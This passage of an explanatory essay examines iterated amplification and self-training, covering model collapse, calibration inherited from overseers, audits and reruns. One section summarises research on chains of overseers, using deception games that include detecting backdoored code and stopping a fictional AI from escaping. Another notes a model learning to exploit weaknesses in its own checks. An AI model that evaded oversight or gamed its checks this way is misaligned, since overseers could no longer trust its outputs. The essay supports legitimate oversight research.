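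The model's initial knowledge also matters. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that majority answers helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general-purpose model improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps. A small Llama model that had not benefited at all did improve when the researchers first trained it on correct solutions that included the reasoning, but not when they first trained it on the final solutions alone. This is a bad sign for the original form of distillation, which also leaves out the reasoning, although here the training came before the voting rather than after it.

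Rahman and colleagues also replaced some of the correct training answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, replacing 30 per cent of the answers did little harm, and some models still improved when 70 per cent were replaced. These targets stayed fixed while the model trained, so its later mistakes couldn't change them. A model may therefore tolerate many of its own common errors in one round and still collapse if its answers in each round become the targets for the next.

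### Harder questions in each round

Majority voting on a fixed set of problems differs from amplification, where the questions get harder as the model improves. *R-Zero* (2025) describes a system closer to amplification, in which one copy of a model learns to write questions that another copy finds difficult, and the second copy trains on its own majority answers. After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model had gained about 6.5 points on mathematics tests. But VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of the model's training answers, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

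This shows that a model can improve while its training answers become less reliable, at least for a few rounds. The drop in reliability doesn't show that the model was getting worse, because the questions were getting harder. According to *R-Diverse*, the early gains of such systems often fade in later rounds, partly because new questions look varied but repeat the same underlying patterns.

Other systems have improved, and have not declined, for as long as researchers ran them. The accuracy of the training answers in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) rose over three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026) trained a model that handles images and text, and its average score was still rising in the fifth round. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model for geospatial questions improved from 61.7 to 70.0 per cent over six rounds and then levelled off, apparently because it had run out of new training data. So collapse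 is not inevitable within a handful of rounds. Each round can include many training steps, but five or six rounds are still too few to rule out a later decline.

Asking the same question in different ways can help keep errors from growing. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the performance of a model trained on majority answers fell to near zero. In one example, it reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer. Training stayed stable when it also included rephrased versions of the questions. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a mistake that the model makes however the question is worded.

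He and colleagues got more lasting improvement on a task where checking is much easier than solving. The model had to combine a few numbers into an expression that equals a target, then check its own solutions. Its checks became less accurate around step 200, as it learned to exploit their weaknesses, but they recovered, and the model kept solving more problems. The researchers conclude that checks such as running a program or verifying a proof are more promising for long training, because a proof checker doesn't change when the model does.

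Amplification has an advantage over majority voting when $H$ can look up some of the sub-answers. In the parcel puzzle, the lookups would have contradicted a model that gave the same name every time. But if the copies can only guess at the sub-answers to a question about life in the city thirty years from now, the loop is little better at correcting errors than majority voting.

### Keeping real data

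Researchers who study model collapse train each generation of a model on text or images that the previous generation produced. Their main result, according to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), is that this repeated training can make the range of the model's output collapse. Shafayat and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that models could avoid collapse if developers added the generated data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

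A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a model estimates the average cost per kilometre of tunnel from 100 real bills, and chance typically puts the estimate off by $10 million. It then generates 100 imaginary bills around its estimate, and the next model estimates the average from those. If each generation uses only the newest bills, the random errors add up, and after 100 generations the typical error is $100 million. If each generation keeps every earlier bill, real and imaginary, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its error matters less, and the typical error after 100 generations is only about $13 million.

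Keeping the real data stops new errors from accumulating, but it doesn't correct errors in the real data. If the first 100 documents were budgets rather than bills, every generation would keep the same bias. Shafayat and colleagues also point out that most of this research is about models that imitate generated data, and that nobody yet knows how far it applies to models that learn from rewards.

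*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to R-Zero. It uses examples from people to guide the model that writes new questions and mixes questions from people into the training. A developer using amplification could likewise keep real tunnel bills in the training data for every round. Such data is hard to find for questions about values or the distant future.

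### Chains of overseers

Repeated rounds also raise the question of whether each trusted model can keep control of its stronger successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one, which becomes the next trusted overseer if the oversight succeeds. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so if each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, a five-step chain would succeed 59 per cent of the time.

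"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured single steps of oversight in four games between language models, in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent it. It then related each model's skill at these games to its general ability, using Elo ratings from a public comparison of chatbots. From this it calculated how often the best chain of overseers would succeed when the final model was 400 Elo points above the first overseer.

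| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate of the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

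Adding steps to a chain can help a great deal, even though every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues calculated that, in some cases where the overseer had an advantage over an equally able opponent, splitting one large gap into several small ones raised the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 per cent. When the opponent had the advantage, a single step was best.

These numbers can't be used as failure rates for amplification, because the models were told to deceive, whereas an overseer's mistake about clay is honest. The researchers also simulated only single steps and multiplied the success rates, and they warn that errors in real steps may depend on each other.

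Engels and colleagues mention iterated amplification as one of the methods behind their work, but their chains include no distillation, so no model in them learns from its overseer's answers. A wrong judgment can make a chain fail, but the next overseer can't learn to believe it.

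## How far should the trained model's quick answers be trusted?

Kahneman and Klein advise against judging an intuition by how confident the person feels about it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and was convinced he could tell how well each would do. The training school's statistics showed that his assessments barely predicted performance, yet he felt just as convinced about the next candidate. Confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, so redundant, flimsy evidence can make people very sure. For example, three newspaper articles that give the same cost for a tunnel can make a reader confident in the figure, even if all three just repeat the project's budget.

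Kahneman and Klein think it is safer to judge an intuition by whether the environment offered valid cues and whether the person had a proper chance to learn them. For a trained model, this means asking where its training targets came from, what kinds of error they contained and whether anyone compared them with the truth.

A model's confidence is easier to examine than a person's because the model gives each possible answer a probability. A developer can test this confidence for two properties, using questions with known answers. A model is calibrated if it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, and likewise at other levels. It discriminates well if it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and 80 per cent confident in everything is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help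 the developer choose which answers to check.

### Calibrated to the overseer

Ordinary training tends to produce calibration as a by-product. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model is right on only 60 per cent of the questions where it is 70 per cent confident. It could lower its average training loss just by being less confident on those questions, and training should make such an easy improvement. In more than 650 tests, they asked models each question many times and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. Models that had only learned to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered immediately.

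In amplification, the training loss measures how well the learner predicts the target, so by the same argument the learner becomes calibrated to the overseer. When the overseer wrongly answers "no" for every tunnel in clay, a learner that gives "no" a probability of almost 100 per cent for these tunnels is predicting the overseer correctly, and every new target will confirm its prediction. Across all tunnels, the learner is almost 100 per cent confident and agrees with the overseer almost 100 per cent of the time, but its answers are correct only 80 per cent of the time.

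Random errors have the opposite effect. If the overseer gets a random fifth of the pump questions wrong, a calibrated learner gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent, although "yes" is always right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) analyses this situation for human annotators. Take all the questions to which a model gives the same score, and let $m$ be the share whose true answer is "yes". If annotators say "yes" to a true "no" with probability $a$, and to a true "yes" with probability $b$, the share of "yes" labels is

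$$a + (b-a)\,m.$$

With $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.8, a true share of 1 is measured as 0.8 and a true share of 0 as 0.2. A developer who knew $a$ and $b$ could solve for $m$. But the formula assumes that, for a given true answer, the chance of an annotator's error doesn't vary with the model's score. The clay mistake breaks this assumption, because the learner scores clay tunnels differently from the rest.

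The learner does not have to copy the overseer perfectly to inherit its miscalibration. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far the two can differ. For yes-or-no questions it amounts to

$$\left|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\right| \le \sqrt{1-e^{-d}},$$

where ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and $d$ measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. If $d$ is 0.01, the two calibration errors are within 10 percentage points of each other. If $d$ is 0.0001, they are within 1 point. An overseer that is nearly certain of everything and wrong a fifth of the time has an error of about 20 points, so a learner that imitates it this closely has an error of between 19 and 21.

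### Confidence after distillation and self-training

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) describes a teacher model that was 74.5 per cent confident on average but right only 44.7 per cent of the time. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities was 48 per cent confident and right 26.6 per cent of the time. A second student learned from a small network that read the teacher's internal activity, and the network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. That student was 35.5 per cent confident and right 29.4 per cent of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) likewise found that the training label determines the pattern of confidence a student acquires, even on questions outside the training domain.

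A teacher can also be confident for good reasons that the student lacks. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied methods in which one model is both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees extra material such as a worked solution. The student learns to sound as certain as someone who has read the solution. On science questions, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31.0 to 49.1 per cent and its average stated confidence from 89.7 to 97.2 per cent.

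Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of training makes overconfidence worse, but in this case the gap they report between confidence and accuracy narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The training more clearly weakened the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. On tasks that used software tools, the chance that a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 39.6 to 8.5 per cent, largely because the model now gave almost every answer nearly the maximum confidence.

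Amplification has the same mismatch, since $H$ sees the sub-answers and any records that someone looked up, while the learner sees only the question. If the targets included $H$'s confidence, the learner could become as certain as someone who had read a tunnel's accounts, without having read them itself. Zhang and colleagues correct for the mismatch by replacing the teacher's stated confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct. On the tool tasks, this almost eliminated the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the measure of discrimination rose to 55.5 per cent. But their main method needs a way to mark the attempts, which $H$ doesn't have for most questions.

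Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can raise its confidence without making it more accurate. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran five rounds in which a small Qwen model answered 3,000 general-knowledge questions and was then trained on its answers. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. Measured from a calibrated starting point, its average confidence ended about 5 points above its accuracy. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent, so a developer who relied only on those answers would have accepted more wrong ones after the training.

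This drift was avoidable. A model that trains on fair samples of its own answers should not, on average, change. Sumit and colleagues traced the extra confidence to training twice on each answer and to a sampling method that cut off unlikely words. When they removed both, the model's answers stayed as varied as at the start, though they tried this only once. Training on only the more confident half of the answers left the model about 5 points overconfident, while training on a random half left it calibrated. They also corrected average confidence after each round, without any new known answers, by rescaling the probabilities until the average uncertainty matched that of the calibrated starting model. However, rescaling generally cannot fix how a model ranks its answers. Rescaling also worked on a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, but Sumit and colleagues compared the training methods only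 on the small one, where most of the effects were only a few points.

Other forms of training affect confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that training on example answers kept it fairly well calibrated, while further training on people's preferences did not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that models trained to follow instructions were worse calibrated than the models they came from. These findings matter if the overseer scores answers instead of supplying them, which Christiano and colleagues expected in many applications. However, *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a form of distillation that improved accuracy and calibration on mathematics problems, partly because the teacher's corrections lowered excessive confidence.

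None of these experiments used an amplified overseer. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers have barely tested whether calibration survives when a smaller agent learns from a larger one. A developer should therefore measure the learner's confidence against known answers rather than assume that training preserved its calibration.

### Four kinds of error in the targets

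How much to trust a quick answer depends on whether errors in the training targets were random or systematic, and whether any available check could have exposed them.

| Errors in the targets | What the learner acquires | Justified trust | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and detectable, such as a depth that a copy sometimes misreads | Mostly the right rule, if there are enough targets and it doesn't memorise them | High for similar questions, up to the accuracy that an audit supports | Corrected targets, more of them, and a larger audit |
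| Random and undetectable, such as a misprint in a tunnel's only record | Mostly the right rule, but nobody can measure how often the targets are wrong | Moderate, because the errors might not be random | Evidence that the errors have separate causes, and tests on similar questions with known answers |
| Systematic and detectable, such as budgets in place of final bills | The mistake, often with high confidence | None for the affected questions until someone corrects the targets and retrains the model | A separate audit of those questions after retraining |
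| Systematic and undetectable, such as a habit of giving too little weight to future passengers | A quick version of the overseer's judgment, including its bias | Only as a prediction of what the overseer would say | New evidence from outside the loop |

The labels apply only if the learner can recognise the pattern in a systematic error. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a learner inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so a mistake that depends on something the learner can't see acts more like a random one.

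A developer often cannot tell whether the undetectable errors in the targets are systematic, because checking whether the wrong answers have something in common requires knowing which answers are wrong. It is therefore safer to assume that some of the undetected errors are systematic.

*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about databases that software compiles from scientific papers. If most papers repeat a wrong value, no purely statistical method can separate it from the truth. The paper recommends using physical laws and records of where each value came from. For tunnels, a developer could reject any estimate below the price of the concrete and label every figure as a budget or a final bill.

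### Skill in neighbouring tasks

A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another that looks similar. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they believe it is the rule among professionals. An auditor who is expert at checking what customers owe a company may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Both professionals and the people watching them have trouble telling where the skill ends.

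Klein has mostly studied experts who notice when a question is beyond their expertise. Structural engineers, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their field and name someone who knows more. Kahneman and Klein associate this caution with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. A model in the training loop is unlikely to learn it unless the overseer sometimes declines to answer, as it did in the 2018 puzzles by returning a question mark.

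Suppose an audit shows that the learner estimates tunnel costs very well. Somebody then asks it whether a contractor is hiding an overrun. The question comes with the same accounts and uses the same vocabulary, and the learner answers just as quickly, but its record on costs is weak evidence of its ability to recognise fraud.

Experiments on language models have given mixed results on how far a skill extends. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on short planning problems usually helped with longer ones. But the training barely helped, and sometimes hurt, when the same procedure appeared in a different form, although a two-stage training method did much better. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), distillation on either grade-school sums or very hard mathematics problems produced large gains, with final scores less than two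 points apart. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes conflicting results on whether easy examples prepare a model for hard questions. A developer therefore has to test each neighbouring task, because neither its subject nor its difficulty reliably predicts whether the skill will carry over.

### Where the model learned and where people use it

The typhoid physician's actions caused a mismatch between his learning setting and his use setting, but Hogarth and colleagues also describe other kinds of mismatch. The use setting may contain cases missing from the learning setting. For instance, a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. The learning setting may also contain cases missing from the use setting, as when the best candidates stop applying and the manager doesn't notice. Or the two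 settings may have nothing in common, as when the manager judges applicants by their looks. Hogarth and Soyer (2016), in *Kind and Wicked Experience in Marketing Management*, add that many errors arise because people assume without thinking that the two settings match.

If training on the overseer's targets counts as learning, the learner may practise on questions much like those it will be used for, because the overseer can produce a target for almost any question. But the questions whose answers can be checked against real outcomes are a much smaller and less typical group. A developer who relies on those checks is like a manager who sees only the people he hired. For example, only finished tunnels have final bills. If a city abandons a tunnel because its cost has tripled, that tunnel never gets a final bill, and the record makes tunnels look cheaper than they are.

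When no outside check exists for a question, a developer has to judge how similar it is to questions that can be checked. A tunnel planned for next year has no final cost yet, but if the ground and construction methods are familiar, the cues that predicted the cost of past tunnels should still apply. The learner's cost estimate then deserves some trust. The learner may have the same documents when asked whether people will be glad of the tunnel in thirty years, but no finished project shows how to answer that question. Its answer is therefore about as trustworthy as the overseer's opinion, less whatever was lost in distillation. Hogarth and colleagues note that even in theory it is unclear how to correct for missing observations, so a developer cannot just apply a standard correction to the unchecked cases.

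### An audit of 300 answers

Suppose a developer picks 300 questions at random from those that customers asked last month. Engineers work out the true answers independently, and the model turns out to have made no errors. If its error rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

A model with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would pass with no errors less than 5 per cent of the time, so the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If the engineers had found one error, that upper limit would have been about 1.6 per cent.

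The limit applies only to questions from the population that the audit sampled. If river tunnels made up 0.5 per cent of last month's questions and the model got every one of them wrong, a sample of 300 would still include no river tunnels about 22 per cent of the time, so the model could pass. Its overall error rate could be below 1 per cent, as the audit indicated, but a city that asked only about river tunnels would get a wrong answer every time. A separate sample of river questions would have exposed the problem. The developer also has to repeat the audit after each round of training, because the new model may make different mistakes.

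The engineers' answers also have to be right. If they missed half of the model's errors at random, the limit would double to about 2 per cent. If they took their figures from a database of budgets, the audit would set no limit on errors in those figures. The engineers should also reach their own answers before seeing the model's, to avoid the misplaced confidence that Recchia and colleagues found in people who saw GPT-4's answer first.

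An error rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable for a customer with one question, but it is too high for amplification, because a group that relies on ten copies of the model can be wrong almost 10 per cent of the time. To show that the model's error rate is below 0.1 per cent, the engineers would have to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

### A quick answer or a slow rerun

Anyone who doubts a quick answer could ask $H$ and the copies to work through the question again. This produces a transcript that a person can read and can expose mistakes from distillation. In the parcel puzzle, the overseer was more accurate than the learner at every depth, so a rerun would usually have been the better choice.

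A slow rerun is not always more reliable than the trained model's quick answer. In the pump example with random errors, a single slow session was wrong 20 per cent of the time, while a learner that had settled on the majority answer of 25 targets was very unlikely to be wrong.

| Source of the error | Would a rerun repeat it? |
|---|---|
| The learner failed to learn the target | No |
| A copy sometimes misreads a depth | Usually not, but the rerun may contain a new slip |
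| A misprint in the only record | Yes |
| $H$ never asks about rain | Yes |
| Every copy gives the budget as the final bill | Yes |

Suppose the quick answers to 1,000 cost questions include 50 errors. In 30 cases the overseer makes the same mistake, and in the other 20 the learner has imitated the overseer badly. The developer has the overseer answer every question again, and it makes 10 random slips on other questions. The quick and slow answers then differ on 30 questions, and the developer can investigate those and correct all 20 imitation errors. The answers agree on the other 970 questions, but 30 of them are still wrong. The error rate has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent, and more reruns would not lower it further.

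Repeated answers may therefore carry much less information than their number suggests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this with rough numerical estimates. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For a typical model, $\rho$ was about 0.92, so 30 answers were worth only 1.08. Taking the answers from different models lowered $\rho$ to 0.59, which made 30 answers worth 1.65.

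Other models also tend to repeat the mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated across companies as within the same company.

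High agreement would be better evidence if wrong answers were scattered. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than half of the model's total probability of error, any answer with a probability above one half must be right. On questions that the tested models tended to get wrong, their errors were more concentrated than that, and agreement would typically have had to exceed 67 to 75 per cent to guarantee a right answer. If every mistaken session reports $1.3 billion for the river tunnel, no level of agreement short of unanimity is enough. Calculating the threshold also requires knowing the right answer, so a developer can't do it for a new question.

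Low agreement among a model's answers can also mislead, by making the model look less reliable than it is. When Nakkiran and colleagues let text-prediction models reason step by step about school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, even though many attempts gave a different one.

A rerun is also less independent of the quick answer than it looks, because $H$ splits the question only once and the copies answer the pieces from distilled intuition. $H$ could split those pieces in turn, but with ten sub-questions each time, three levels would require 1,000 answers at the bottom. Splitting further would remove mistakes the copies picked up while learning to answer the larger pieces. The question about rain would still be missing, and a copy at the bottom could still give the tunnel's budget as its final bill.
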